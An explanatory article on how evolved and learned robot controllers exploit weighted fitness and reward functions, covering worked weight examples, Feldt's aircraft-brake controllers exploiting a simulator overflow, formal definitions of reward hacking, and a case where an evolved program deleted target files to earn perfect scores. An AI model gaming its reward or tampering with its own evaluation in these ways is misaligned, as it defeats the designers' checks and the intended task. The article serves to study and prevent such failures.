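# How evolved and learned controllers satisfy weighted multi-term fitness functions in unintended ways

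## Scoring a controller with a weighted sum

A controller is a program or neural network that maps what a system senses to what it does next. It can turn a small wheeled robot's distance readings into wheel speeds, or a walking machine's joint angles into motor torques. Engineers can write controllers by hand, but for many tasks they know what the robot should achieve without knowing how it should move, so they use a search procedure to find one. The procedure scores each candidate with a formula called the fitness function. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it a reward function, and engineers who want a low score call it a cost function.

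Designers usually care about several things, such as speed, energy use and collisions. They commonly multiply each quantity by a weight and add the results to get a single score. The search then favours whatever scores best, which is sometimes a behaviour the designer would reject on seeing it. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Whether it happens depends a good deal on the arithmetic of the sum.

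### Evolution and reinforcement learning

Artificial evolution works on a population of controllers. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a review of the field, describes the usual cycle. The first generation consists of random codes. The procedure translates each code into a controller, runs the robot in its environment for some time, and computes a fitness value from the robot's behaviour. High scorers become parents, and mutation and crossover (mixing two parents' codes) produce their offspring. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule is met.

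*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) is the main survey of how researchers score such robots. Many of the experiments it covers used 20 to 100 controllers per generation and needed 20 to 300 generations. That is slow on real hardware. One run of 50 generations on a service robot over a metre tall took about 200 hours.

Reinforcement learning typically adjusts a single controller, which its practitioners call a policy. Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina (2023), in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning*, set out the loop: the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is one number, along with the new state. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over time:

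$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Usually a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that lead to a higher return.

Evolution typically works from one number per trial, and reinforcement learning from one number per time step. In both cases the number is a weighted sum of terms such as speed, energy and collisions, so a fast controller that hits things can get the same score as a slow one that doesn't.

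### The formula

Written out in full, the score of a controller is

$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, g_i(x_{i,t,m})$$

Here $x_{i,t,m}$ is the $i$-th measured quantity at time step $t$ of test case $m$, and $g_i$ is a function applied to that measurement. Each $g_i(x)$ is a term, $w_i$ is its weight, and the whole expression is a weighted sum. When a term is positive, a positive weight makes it a reward and a negative weight makes it a penalty.

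Published versions often show only the innermost sum, over the terms. *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025), which trains a four-legged robot with an arm, gives the total reward as $r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and the learning algorithm adds up the rewards over time. Nelson and colleagues found that researchers in evolutionary work commonly average the score over the time steps of a trial. Some also average over several trials, and one group scored each controller on 64 full trials before applying selection.

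Some designers multiply their terms instead. A well-known obstacle-avoidance experiment in the survey used

$$f = \text{mean}(v_l, v_r)\,\bigl(1 - \sqrt{|v_l - v_r|}\bigr)\,(1 - s_{ir})$$

where $v_l$ and $v_r$ are the left and right wheel speeds and $s_{ir}$ is the strongest reading from the proximity sensors. The factors pay for moving, for going straight and for staying clear of walls. In a product, a zero in any factor wipes out the rest. In a sum, a large enough gain on one term can make up for total failure on another.

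The function $g_i$ can be almost anything, but a few forms recur. *CARO* (2026), on four-legged locomotion, lists fourteen terms, and most of the forms appear side by side:

- The penalty on vertical velocity squares the measurement.
- The standstill penalty adds up absolute deviations of the joints from their default pose.
- The collision penalty counts the body parts whose contact force exceeds a threshold.
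- The reward for following a commanded speed is $\exp(-\|\text{error}\|^2/\sigma)$, which has a built-in cap: it is 1 when the error is zero, and once it has sunk close to 0 a still larger error costs almost nothing more.

The choice of function can change which behaviour wins, quite apart from the weights.

A term's influence on the score depends on its weight times its typical size. In *CARO*, the weights run from −10 for exceeding a joint's position limit to −0.00000025 for joint acceleration, a ratio of forty million. Acceleration can still matter because its squared values are large. An acceleration of 1,000 units at a single joint would subtract 0.25 points, compared with a maximum of one point for following the commanded speed perfectly.

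Designers also disagree on the weights. *HORIZON* (2026), also on legged robots, uses many of the same terms as *CARO*. Both penalize vertical velocity with a weight of −2.0, but the weight on body tilt is −2.5 in *HORIZON* and −0.2 in *CARO*. The robots and training methods differ, so neither value is necessarily a mistake, but designers have no theory for deriving these weights. Doitsidis, Tsourveloudis and Piperidis (2009), in *Evolution of fuzzy controllers for robotic vehicles*, observed that researchers mostly choose fitness functions for mobile robots empirically, and that the resulting controllers depend heavily on the choice.

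### Why designers add terms

Most scores contain a primary term, which measures the task itself, and auxiliary terms, which shape how the robot does the task. In *CARO*, two of the fourteen terms measure how well the robot follows its commanded motion, and the other twelve are auxiliary. Designers have two main reasons for including auxiliary terms, even though scoring only success would seem safer.

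Scoring only success gives no guidance early on. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a robot that must find objects and carry them to a nest, where the obvious score is the number of objects at the nest when the trial ends. A random controller in a large arena will almost never deliver one, so every member of the first generation scores zero and selection has no basis for favoring any of them. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. The usual remedy is to reward partial progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk* (2023) describes a mobile robot that earns 200 points for reaching its goal, another 200 for reaching an intermediate waypoint, and 1 point for every time step in which it gets closer.

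The other reason is that rewarding only success permits wasteful or damaging behaviour, such as a robot scraping along a wall to reach its goal. *Learning to Recover* (2025), on robots that must get up after a fall, therefore separates "task rewards" from "behavior rewards" and includes a penalty for body collisions that could damage the machine. *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy* similarly penalises contact between body and arm, penalises motor torque to save energy, and notes that such terms need tuning for each robot.

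A penalty of this kind discourages a behavior without forbidding it. In the simulated arm task of *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), the tip can pass straight through a pillar and still reach the goal, with a default penalty of 0.2 for each time step inside. The designers first tried ending the episode at any collision, but in those preliminary runs the policy without their additional safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate, which left no useful comparison. They also apply a small constant penalty per step, which discourages long detours, so the policy has to trade path length against safety.

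*evo to devo* (Doncieux, 2014) names the two motives. A "goal refiner" adds requirements and so changes which behaviour is optimal. A "process helper" is meant to make the search more efficient without changing the optimum. The distinction comes from *Beyond black-box optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014), a review of what drives selection in evolutionary robotics.

A term intended as a helper can act as a refiner. For example, the crowd-navigation robot gets points for moving closer to the goal, which were meant to lead it there, but a robot can also collect them by moving back and forth nearby without ever arriving. The designers added a term of −2 for every step to discourage this. *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026) addresses the same possibility by rewarding each ring of progress around the target only once.

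Fitness functions with a single term also need care. One group in the Nelson survey scored modular robots only on distance travelled, and let each robot settle before measuring so that falling over would not count as distance.

### How much the designer already knows

Every term contains a guess about what a good solution looks like. Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions by how much of this prior knowledge they contain. Their basic distinction is between behavioural terms, which measure how the robot acts, and aggregate terms, which measure what it has accomplished by whatever means. The last column below counts the 53 works in their summary tables.

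| Class of fitness function | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Copying known correct outputs | Very high | outside the survey's scope |
| Behavioural | Acting as the designer expects a solution to act | High | 10 |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill first, then harder ones | Moderate to high | 5 |
| Tailored | Some degree of task completion, often with behavioural terms | Moderate | 24 |
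| Environmental incremental | The task, in steadily harder surroundings | Moderate | 2 |
| Competitive | Doing better than other evolving robots | Very low to moderate | 2 |
| Aggregate | Completing the task | Very low | 10 |

Behavioural and tailored functions account for 34 of the 53, and according to the survey, designers develop both by trial and error, guided by their expertise. In the functions that use the most prior knowledge, the designer more or less writes the solution into the score. For one eight-legged robot, the formula specified which way each side should move in each of four sensor conditions, which according to the survey amounts to programming a known solution indirectly.

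The evidence that the extra knowledge helps is mixed, despite its popularity. *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) tested four of the classes in simulation, on tasks including obstacle avoidance and homing in on a goal, and confirmed that more prior knowledge can make a task easier. But in an earlier box-pushing experiment in the survey, the simplest of four fitness functions reportedly gave the best controllers. It scored the distance the box moved minus half the final distance between box and robot. Nelson and colleagues caution that this comparison was not statistically strong enough to generalise. They also note that failed attempts to evolve controllers probably went unpublished, so their tables can't show how often a plausible-looking score produced a useless one.

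### A worked example

One of the tailored functions in the survey awards points to a group of real wheeled robots. Each robot starts with 4,096 points and gains 10 for every second of forward movement. It loses 30 for a forward command that lasts less than 15 seconds, and 10 for a collision while driving forward. A collision therefore cancels the points from one second of forward movement.

Suppose a designer wants a two-wheeled robot to drive around a room, and scores each one-minute trial on speed, collisions and energy. Speed is the average rate at which the wheels turn, in either direction, as a fraction of the maximum. The collision term is the number of collisions, and energy is the fraction of full power used. The designer gives speed a weight of +10 and energy a weight of −4, but hesitates between −0.5 and −2 for collisions, both of which seem reasonable.

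| Behaviour | Speed | Collisions | Energy | Score with collisions at −0.5 | Score with collisions at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives well | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | **5.0** | 2.0 |
| Spins on the spot | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.4 | **4.4** |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the lighter penalty, the good driver scores 8 for speed, loses 1 for its two bumps and 2 for energy, and wins. With the heavier penalty, it loses 4 for the bumps, and the spinning robot wins 4.4 to 2. The two tie at a collision weight of −0.8. A designer who raises the penalty past that point for safety gets a robot that goes nowhere, and cannot tell this from the winning score. Spinning is also easy to find because it takes only two constant wheel commands, which a random controller can produce by chance.

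The energy weight can cause a similar problem. If the designer keeps the collision weight at −2 but changes the energy weight from −4 to −16, perhaps because the battery is small, the driver scores −4.0 and the spinner −0.4, so the robot that stands still wins with a score of zero.

The designer measured the wrong thing, since wheels can spin without the robot travelling, and real fitness functions often guard against this. One in the Nelson survey adds the two signed wheel speeds and subtracts the absolute difference between them, so driving straight at full speed scores 2 and spinning in place at full speed scores −2. If the invented robot's speed term likewise measured ground covered, the spinner would earn nothing for speed and drop to −1.6, and the good driver would win under both settings in the table. But the driver would still bump into things twice a minute and score only 6 before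 collisions, so standing still would beat it at any collision weight more negative than −3.

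## An evolved aircraft brake, examined term by term

The room-driving robot and its weights are invented, but *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a real experiment in evolving controllers for an aircraft brake, and gives both the penalties and the results. In Feldt's early runs, a fault in the simulator gave excellent scores to useless controllers. After fixing it, he ran the search with two weights on one of the penalties, so his tables also provide some evidence of what doubling a weight does.

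Feldt was studying software fault tolerance, not fitness functions. Some safety-critical systems run several programs written to the same specification and choose an output by vote, in the hope that the programs won't all fail on the same input. Hiring several teams to write them is expensive, and programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Feldt proposed evolving the programs instead, using genetic programming, an evolutionary method in which each candidate is a small computer program. He varied the settings of the search to make the programs differ.

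### The braking task

An aircraft landing on a runway hooks onto a cable, which pulls tape off two drums. A computer slows the aircraft by applying pressure to the drums. The controller runs once every 10 metres of cable. It reads values such as the length of cable already out and the speed of the drum, then sets the pressure for the next 10 metres. The aircraft weigh between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second, with at most 88.1 million joules of energy.

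None of the readings gives the aircraft's mass, although the right braking force depends on it. Stopping an aircraft with the maximum energy within the available 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons (kN), ignoring drag. The same force would slow a 4,000 kg aircraft at about 6.7 g (6.7 times the acceleration of gravity), more than twice what the specification allows for the pilot. A good controller therefore has to infer from the first part of the braking whether the aircraft is light or heavy.

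### Four penalties

Feldt took most of the requirements from a US Air Force specification and turned them into four criteria:

| Criterion | Limit | What the limit protects |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 335 m | Aircraft, from running out of tape |
| Cable force | 360 kN | Cable and tape |
| Retardation (deceleration) | 2.8 g | Pilot |
| Hook force | Varies with mass and speed | Structure of the aircraft |

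The simulator computed a penalty on each criterion for each test aircraft. The score of a controller was the sum over all four criteria and all 25 test aircraft:

$$P = \sum_{j=1}^{25}\left(P_j^{\text{stop}} + P_j^{\text{cable}} + P_j^{\text{ret}} + P_j^{\text{hook}}\right)$$

Lower scores are better, and a perfect controller scores zero. Each criterion's maximum penalty acts as its weight, since the formula has no explicit weights. The maximum penalty for retardation was 1,000 points in half of the settings and 2,000 in the other half.

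In Feldt's stopping-distance example, the maximum penalty is 1,000 points. A controller receives 800 if the aircraft runs past 335 metres, however slowly it is moving. A "guiding" penalty adds up to 200 more, in proportion to the aircraft's speed at that point. The guiding penalty helps with the bootstrap problem because it separates programs that nearly stopped the aircraft from those that hardly braked.

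Half of the settings also included a small linear penalty of up to 30 points for an aircraft that stopped away from the target distance. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002), the thesis that collects this work, gives the target as 275 metres in a follow-up experiment. If the first experiment used the same target, the penalty was about 0.1 points for stopping a metre short and 0.5 for stopping a metre long. Without the linear penalty, a controller that stopped every aircraft one metre before the end of the tape scored as well on this criterion as one that always hit the target.

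Most of the penalty applies as soon as the force on the pilot exceeds the limit. A controller that subjects the pilot to 2.79 g receives a penalty of 0 to 30 points. At 2.81 g the penalty is a little over 800 points, and it is capped at 1,000. The other three criteria have penalties of a similar shape.

### The false reading

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes that Feldt co-authored, describes his first run of the search. He expected it to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt looked for a mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then examined the simulator.

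According to Lehman and colleagues, the controllers overflowed the force calculation by braking so hard that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated almost no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. On a real runway, the same command would have done great damage.

A single false reading could satisfy several terms because three of the four criteria depend on the same force. The cable carries the braking force, the hook passes it on to the aircraft, and retardation is that force divided by the aircraft's mass. If the simulator computes a force of zero, all three penalties become zero. Each penalty has a maximum of 1,000, so this removes up to 3,000 of the 4,000 points that a controller could lose on one aircraft. The four criteria therefore check only two separate things, whether the aircraft stopped and how hard the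 cable pulled. Changing the weights would not have helped, because any weight multiplied by a penalty of zero is still zero.

Zero force doesn't explain the stopping distance, because an aircraft with no force on it doesn't stop. Lehman and colleagues write that the simulator computed zero force only some of the time, so there may have been real braking in between, but they don't explain how the aircraft stopped.

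Feldt's own earlier account, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), differs in the details. He writes that the controllers returned "not a number" (NaN) at a particular point in the simulation. NaN is the value a computer produces for an undefined operation, such as zero divided by zero. The simulator mishandled it and recorded the goal as achieved without the controller having expended any energy.

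NaN could also explain the stopping distance. The simulator was written in Java, where checking whether NaN is greater than another number always returns false. Suppose the scoring code checked whether the force exceeded 360 kN, the retardation exceeded 2.8 g and the aircraft's position exceeded 335 metres. If NaN had spread to all three quantities, the controller would have avoided every penalty. This is a guess, because neither account describes the scoring code.

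The two accounts may also describe the same fault. In Java, a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity rather than zero, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, so an enormous braking command could have led to NaN a few steps later. Where the accounts conflict, the 2002 one is probably more reliable, because Feldt wrote it only a few years after the event and it matches how Java handles such numbers. The later account also places the system on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt's own papers describe a runway.

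The exploit worked so well that the fault was easy to notice. Feldt recalls that every controller in the population soon used it, and that he found the cause by tracing one simulated landing step by step. He fixed the simulator, reviewed the code for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

The 1998 paper doesn't mention any of this. In it, Feldt warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors and calls it "a single point of failure", because every evolved program depends on it. A reader who knew only that paper would probably take this as a general precaution. Feldt later observed that other researchers had similar experiences but few reported such faults in their final papers.

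### Results with the repaired simulator

The published experiment varied eight parameters, each with two possible values. Four determined what the programs could contain, such as sines, exponentials or subroutines. Three affected the evaluation, including the maximum retardation penalty and whether the linear penalty was used. The last was the mutation rate. Feldt used a standard statistical design to choose 16 of the 256 possible combinations and ran the search five times with each.

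Each run had 1,000 programs per generation and lasted 200 generations. Each program was tested on 25 aircraft, so a run included about five million simulated landings. The 80 runs took five days in total.

Feldt then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 aircraft, covering 100 masses and 100 speeds for each mass. Exceeding any of the four limits counted as a failure. On average, the programs failed on 1,299 aircraft. The best failed on 392 and the worst on 3,609.

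This failure count is a fairer way to compare settings than the score, because it doesn't depend on the weights. But it came from the same simulator, so a controller that exploited the original fault would probably have passed most of the 10,000 tests too.

Chance made a large difference to the outcome. The best program came from setting 14, and another run with exactly the same setting produced a program that failed on 2,240 aircraft. The test aircraft also varied greatly in difficulty. On 22 of them, 79 of the 80 programs failed, although no aircraft defeated all 80. Feldt found three areas of difficulty:

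- With light, fast aircraft, programs mostly exceeded the retardation limit. He suspected that they made no proper use of the aircraft's mass.
- Clusters of failures on hook force appeared in the middle of the range. The specification sets this limit only at certain combinations of mass and speed, and the clusters lay just below those points.
- With heavy, fast aircraft, programs exceeded the hook limit or braked too weakly at the start and ran out of tape.

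Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, looked more closely at these failures in a larger set of 400 programs, from 25 runs with each of 16 settings. Some programs did better on retardation and worse on stopping distance, and others did the reverse. Feldt took this as a sign of a fundamental trade-off between the two criteria. The unknown mass would produce such a trade-off, because a program that can't tell a light aircraft from a heavy one must brake either too hard for the light one or too gently for the heavy one.

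None of the 400 programs exceeded the cable limit, so by the end of the search that term did little or nothing to separate good programs. Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. When programs failed on retardation with light, fast aircraft, they often exceeded 2.8 g only slightly, but because of the step in the penalty they still received most of the maximum penalty.

### What happened when the penalty doubled

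Feldt raised the maximum retardation penalty to 2,000 in half of the settings so that programs would prioritize this criterion over the others. His paper leaves the effects of individual parameters to later analysis, but it prints the settings and all 80 failure counts. The figures below are calculated from those tables, and Feldt did not report them himself.

| | Maximum retardation penalty 1,000 | Maximum retardation penalty 2,000 |
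|---|---|---|
| Programs | 40 | 40 |
| Average failures per 10,000 aircraft | 1,101 | 1,497 |
| Average without settings 4 and 9 | 1,101 | 1,183 |
| Programs among the ten best | 5 | 5 |
| Programs among the ten worst | 0 | 10 |

With the doubled penalty, programs failed on nearly 400 more aircraft on average. The standard deviation of the 80 counts is 713, so the standard error of the difference between two groups of 40 is roughly 160. The gap is about two and a half times that, which makes chance alone an unlikely explanation. It is still possible, especially since the experiment varied eight parameters and any of them could have shown a large gap by luck.

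Half of the ten best programs came from settings with the doubled penalty, so the doubling did not prevent the search from finding good programs. But all ten of the worst programs also came from those settings, seven of them from just two, numbers 4 and 9. Leaving out those two reduces the gap from nearly 400 failures to about 80.

Besides the doubled penalty, settings 4 and 9 had three things in common. Their programs received average speed and average retardation instead of more direct readings of drum speed and time, they used the linear penalty, and they trained on 25 evenly spaced test aircraft instead of random ones. No setting with the lower penalty had all three, so it is impossible to tell whether this combination would have done just as badly without the doubled penalty. Only 16 of the 256 possible combinations were tested, so the effect of any one parameter is confounded, or mixed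 up, with the joint effects of certain groups of three others.

The choice of readings seemed to matter even more than the penalty. Programs with the averages failed on 1,538 aircraft, compared with 1,060 for those with the more direct readings. Settings 4 and 9 also contribute to that gap.

### A possible explanation

If the doubled penalty did cause more failures, the reason may be how the criteria trade off against each other. The explanation below is conjecture and assumes that the other three criteria kept a maximum of 1,000 points, as Feldt's aim of giving retardation priority implies.

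With the lower penalty, barely exceeding the 2.8 g retardation limit adds 800 penalty points, the same as barely failing any other criterion. With the doubled penalty, it adds 1,600, the same as barely failing two other criteria. The search should then accept up to two failures on other criteria to avoid one on retardation. But the final test counts each failed aircraft once, whichever limit the controller exceeded.

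Imagine two controllers that do equally well except on a few of the 25 test aircraft. One brakes hard and slightly exceeds 2.8 g on three light aircraft. The other brakes more gently and lets four heavy aircraft roll slowly past 335 metres.

| Controller | Failed aircraft | Penalty at maximum 1,000 | Penalty at maximum 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard | 3 | **2,400** | 4,800 |
| Brakes gently | 4 | 3,200 | **3,200** |

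The controller that brakes hard fails on fewer aircraft, and with the lower penalty it also has the better score. Doubling the penalty gives the other controller the better score. This reversal matters because Feldt's system chose parents by tournament, comparing five programs at a time and picking the one with the best score. The margin made no difference, so changing a weight affects the search only when it changes which program ranks higher.

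The gentle controller's failures may also be more serious. Feldt describes running past the end of the tape as fatal, whereas many of the retardation failures were slight. If this explanation is right, a designer who doubled the penalty to protect pilots would have sent more aircraft off the end of the runway.

Separate failure counts for each criterion would test this. If the explanation is right, doubling the penalty should lead to fewer retardation failures and more stopping-distance failures. The published tables record only whether a program failed on an aircraft, not which limit it exceeded. The larger set of 400 programs would reduce the effect of chance, but Feldt pooled them instead of comparing the settings. More runs of the same 16 settings would also not remove the confounding.

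Feldt's later choice of design options fits the idea that the doubled retardation penalty did harm. For an experiment with 435 programs, he chose seven options and left out those that had raised the failure rate in his earlier work. The seven include a tripled penalty on stopping distance but not the doubled retardation penalty. However, he doesn't say why he dropped any particular option, and the linear penalty and the higher mutation rate are also missing from the list.

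## What counts as unintended satisfaction

The brake controllers that exploited the simulator's fault and the room-driving robot that spun on the spot each scored better than a controller the designer would have preferred.

### A definition based on pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a formal definition, the first by their own account. They compare two reward functions. The proxy is the score that the search optimises, and the true reward expresses what the designer wants. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of controller $\pi$ under either function. The two functions are hackable if some change of controller, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

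$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

If no two controllers fit this description, the functions are unhackable. The room-driving robot's score was hackable under the heavier collision penalty.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| Value to the owner (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Points in the proxy | Hackable? | Why |
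|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No set of rooms scores higher and is worth less |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen, which is worth more |

So a proxy can leave out a room, or get the weights wrong, and still be safe. But a small change can make it unsafe. The last two rows use the same proxy and differ only in the kitchen's value to the owner.

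### Why unhackable pairs are rare

The cleaning robot has only eight possible controllers, one for each set of rooms. Most controllers can vary by small degrees, and then almost any error in the proxy makes it hackable. The reason is that the return is linear in what reinforcement-learning researchers call visit counts. The visit count $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the number of times that controller $\pi$ can be expected to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The return is then

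$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

which is another weighted sum, with the rewards as weights.

A robot might have a true reward of 1 point for each visit to place A or place B and nothing elsewhere, and a proxy reward that differs only in giving 0.9 points for B. If a change to its controller leads, on average, to one more visit to A, 1.05 fewer to B and 0.05 more elsewhere, the proxy return rises by 1 − 0.945 = 0.055, while the true return falls by 0.05. If the error in the weight were smaller, such a change would still exist, but it would have to be chosen more precisely. Unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, there is some direction in which one rises and the other falls.

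This argument works only if the controller can move in that direction, so the theorem requires the set of controllers to contain an open set. Roughly, this means that some controllers stay in the set when their action probabilities shift slightly in any combination. Under this condition, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the controllers in the set identically, or if one of them gives every controller in the set the same return.

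The set of all randomised controllers meets the condition. The set of controllers that come within a given margin of the best proxy return also meets it, so considering only good optimisers doesn't help. So does the set of nearly deterministic controllers, which almost always choose the same action in a given state.

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of controllers. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of controllers with at least two different patterns of visits, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the controllers exactly as the true reward does. This result covers the set of all deterministic controllers, which is finite because they assume finitely many states and actions. However, the proof shows only that such a proxy exists, so a designer who writes down a plausible score has no particular reason to expect it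 to be unhackable.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward depends only on the current state and action, and as stated it does not cover a robot with continuous sensor readings. More importantly, a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, because the definition counts every misranked pair, including pairs that no search would find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such an agent would have a poor dishwashing score but a very high true return, which is enough to make the dishwashing score hackable.

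### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Unintended satisfaction occurs when a search produces a controller whose behaviour scores higher than another behaviour the system could have performed, but the designer, having seen both, rejects it in favour of the lower-scoring one. The term is narrower than "hackable", which applies to nearly every score and so is little help in describing any particular result.

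Acceptable trade-offs don't count as unintended satisfaction. All of Feldt's brake programs failed on some aircraft, but a designer might still accept the best one. The good driver in the room example bumps into things twice a minute, though its designer still prefers it to the alternatives.

A stuck search can produce the same behaviour as unintended satisfaction, but it is a different problem. Suppose the search for a room-driving robot returns a controller that stands still. With the original weights, driving well scores higher, so the search has failed to find a controller that drives well, and more computing time might help. With the heavier energy weight, standing still scores higher, so the fault is in the fitness function and more computing time won't help. The designer can distinguish the two cases by writing a passable driving controller by hand and comparing its score with the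 score for standing still.

An unwanted behaviour counts as unintended satisfaction if it scores higher than the wanted one, even if a higher score is possible. Skalse and colleagues point out that many known cases of reward hacking were not optimal under the proxy, and that better optimisation sometimes brings sudden changes in behaviour.

Some surprising solutions are good. In an anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. A well-known design does this by connecting each light sensor to the opposite wheel. Some of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light in loops. This method still worked at high speed, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often, although it looked wasteful. Unlike the room robot, which failed because its spinning took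 it nowhere, these robots reached their target.

### Four sources

A weighted sum adds up terms of the form $w_i\,g_i(x_i)$, and each part can be at fault:

| Source | Part of the formula | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing term | A quantity absent from the sum | A lens over 20 metres thick | Add a term or a limit |
| Wrong exchange rate | The weight $w_i$ | The robot that stands still to save energy | Change the weight |
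| Wrongly shaped term | The function $g_i$ | Creatures that fall over instead of walking | Change the function |
| False measurement | The reading $x_i$ | The brake simulator's false force | Fix the simulator or sensor |

Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolved lens design that outperformed two families of supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two. It met every formal specification, but nobody had specified a reasonable thickness.

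Giving a term the wrong relative weight can do harm even when the term is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through an intermediate state on its way to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives a reward of just $M/20$ for being in the intermediate state, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there instead of going on to the goal.

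Some false measurements come from interference with the scoring process rather than accidents in the simulator. In another of the anecdotes, an evolutionary method for repairing software scored each program by comparing its output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program perfect marks. Researchers call this reward tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering. The missing term in this example would then be a penalty for deleting the files.

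The other boundaries can also be unclear. The room robot's problem could equally be described as a badly chosen quantity, wheel speed, or as a missing term for distance travelled. In practice, it helps to look for the smallest change to the fitness function that would make the wanted behaviour score highest.

### How much a missing term can cost

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy can mislead, but not that it will or how badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, get a stronger result for missing terms by assuming more. In their model:

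- The world has $L$ attributes, and the designer's utility rises with every one of them.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy covers fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each one it covers.
- The robot keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would improve the proxy's value, so the state could not have been final.

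Their main example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but score only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The starting values and the floor of zero below are invented:

| Stage | Each scored attribute | Each unscored attribute | Proxy | Total value |
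|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the total value rise together, because the system had been neglecting the scored attributes. After the midpoint, further gains in the proxy lower the total value. A designer who checked the system early would have concluded that the score was working.

With a floor of zero, the damage in this example is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which it can become arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be compact. Loosely, states far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, fully optimising the proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided the floor of an unscored attribute is low enough.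 If it doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns on each attribute, or rising costs, usually satisfy the condition.

The model suits some controllers better than others. A search that stops after 200 generations may never get past the midpoint. The model also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, which they don't always do. Three of the four criteria for Feldt's brake depend on the same force, so leaving out the cable term might have made little difference.

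In the same model, if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, the designer can score the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, let the robot improve them for a while, and then revise the list. Each round is guaranteed to raise utility until the most important attributes matter equally. In the example, the designer would revise the score before the midpoint, while revenue and engagement were still the neglected attributes.

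### Falling, jumping and walking on elbows

For his 1994 virtual creatures, Karl Sims evolved block-built bodies together with the neural networks that moved them. According to Lehman and colleagues, he scored locomotion by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to keep going.

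This is unintended satisfaction by the definition above, because a tall creature that fell presumably outscored slow walkers that Sims would have preferred. The speed readings were correct, and there were no other terms to balance against them. The fault was in the speed term, which averaged speed from the first moment and so rewarded energy the creature had before it moved. Sims gave each creature time to settle before scoring began.

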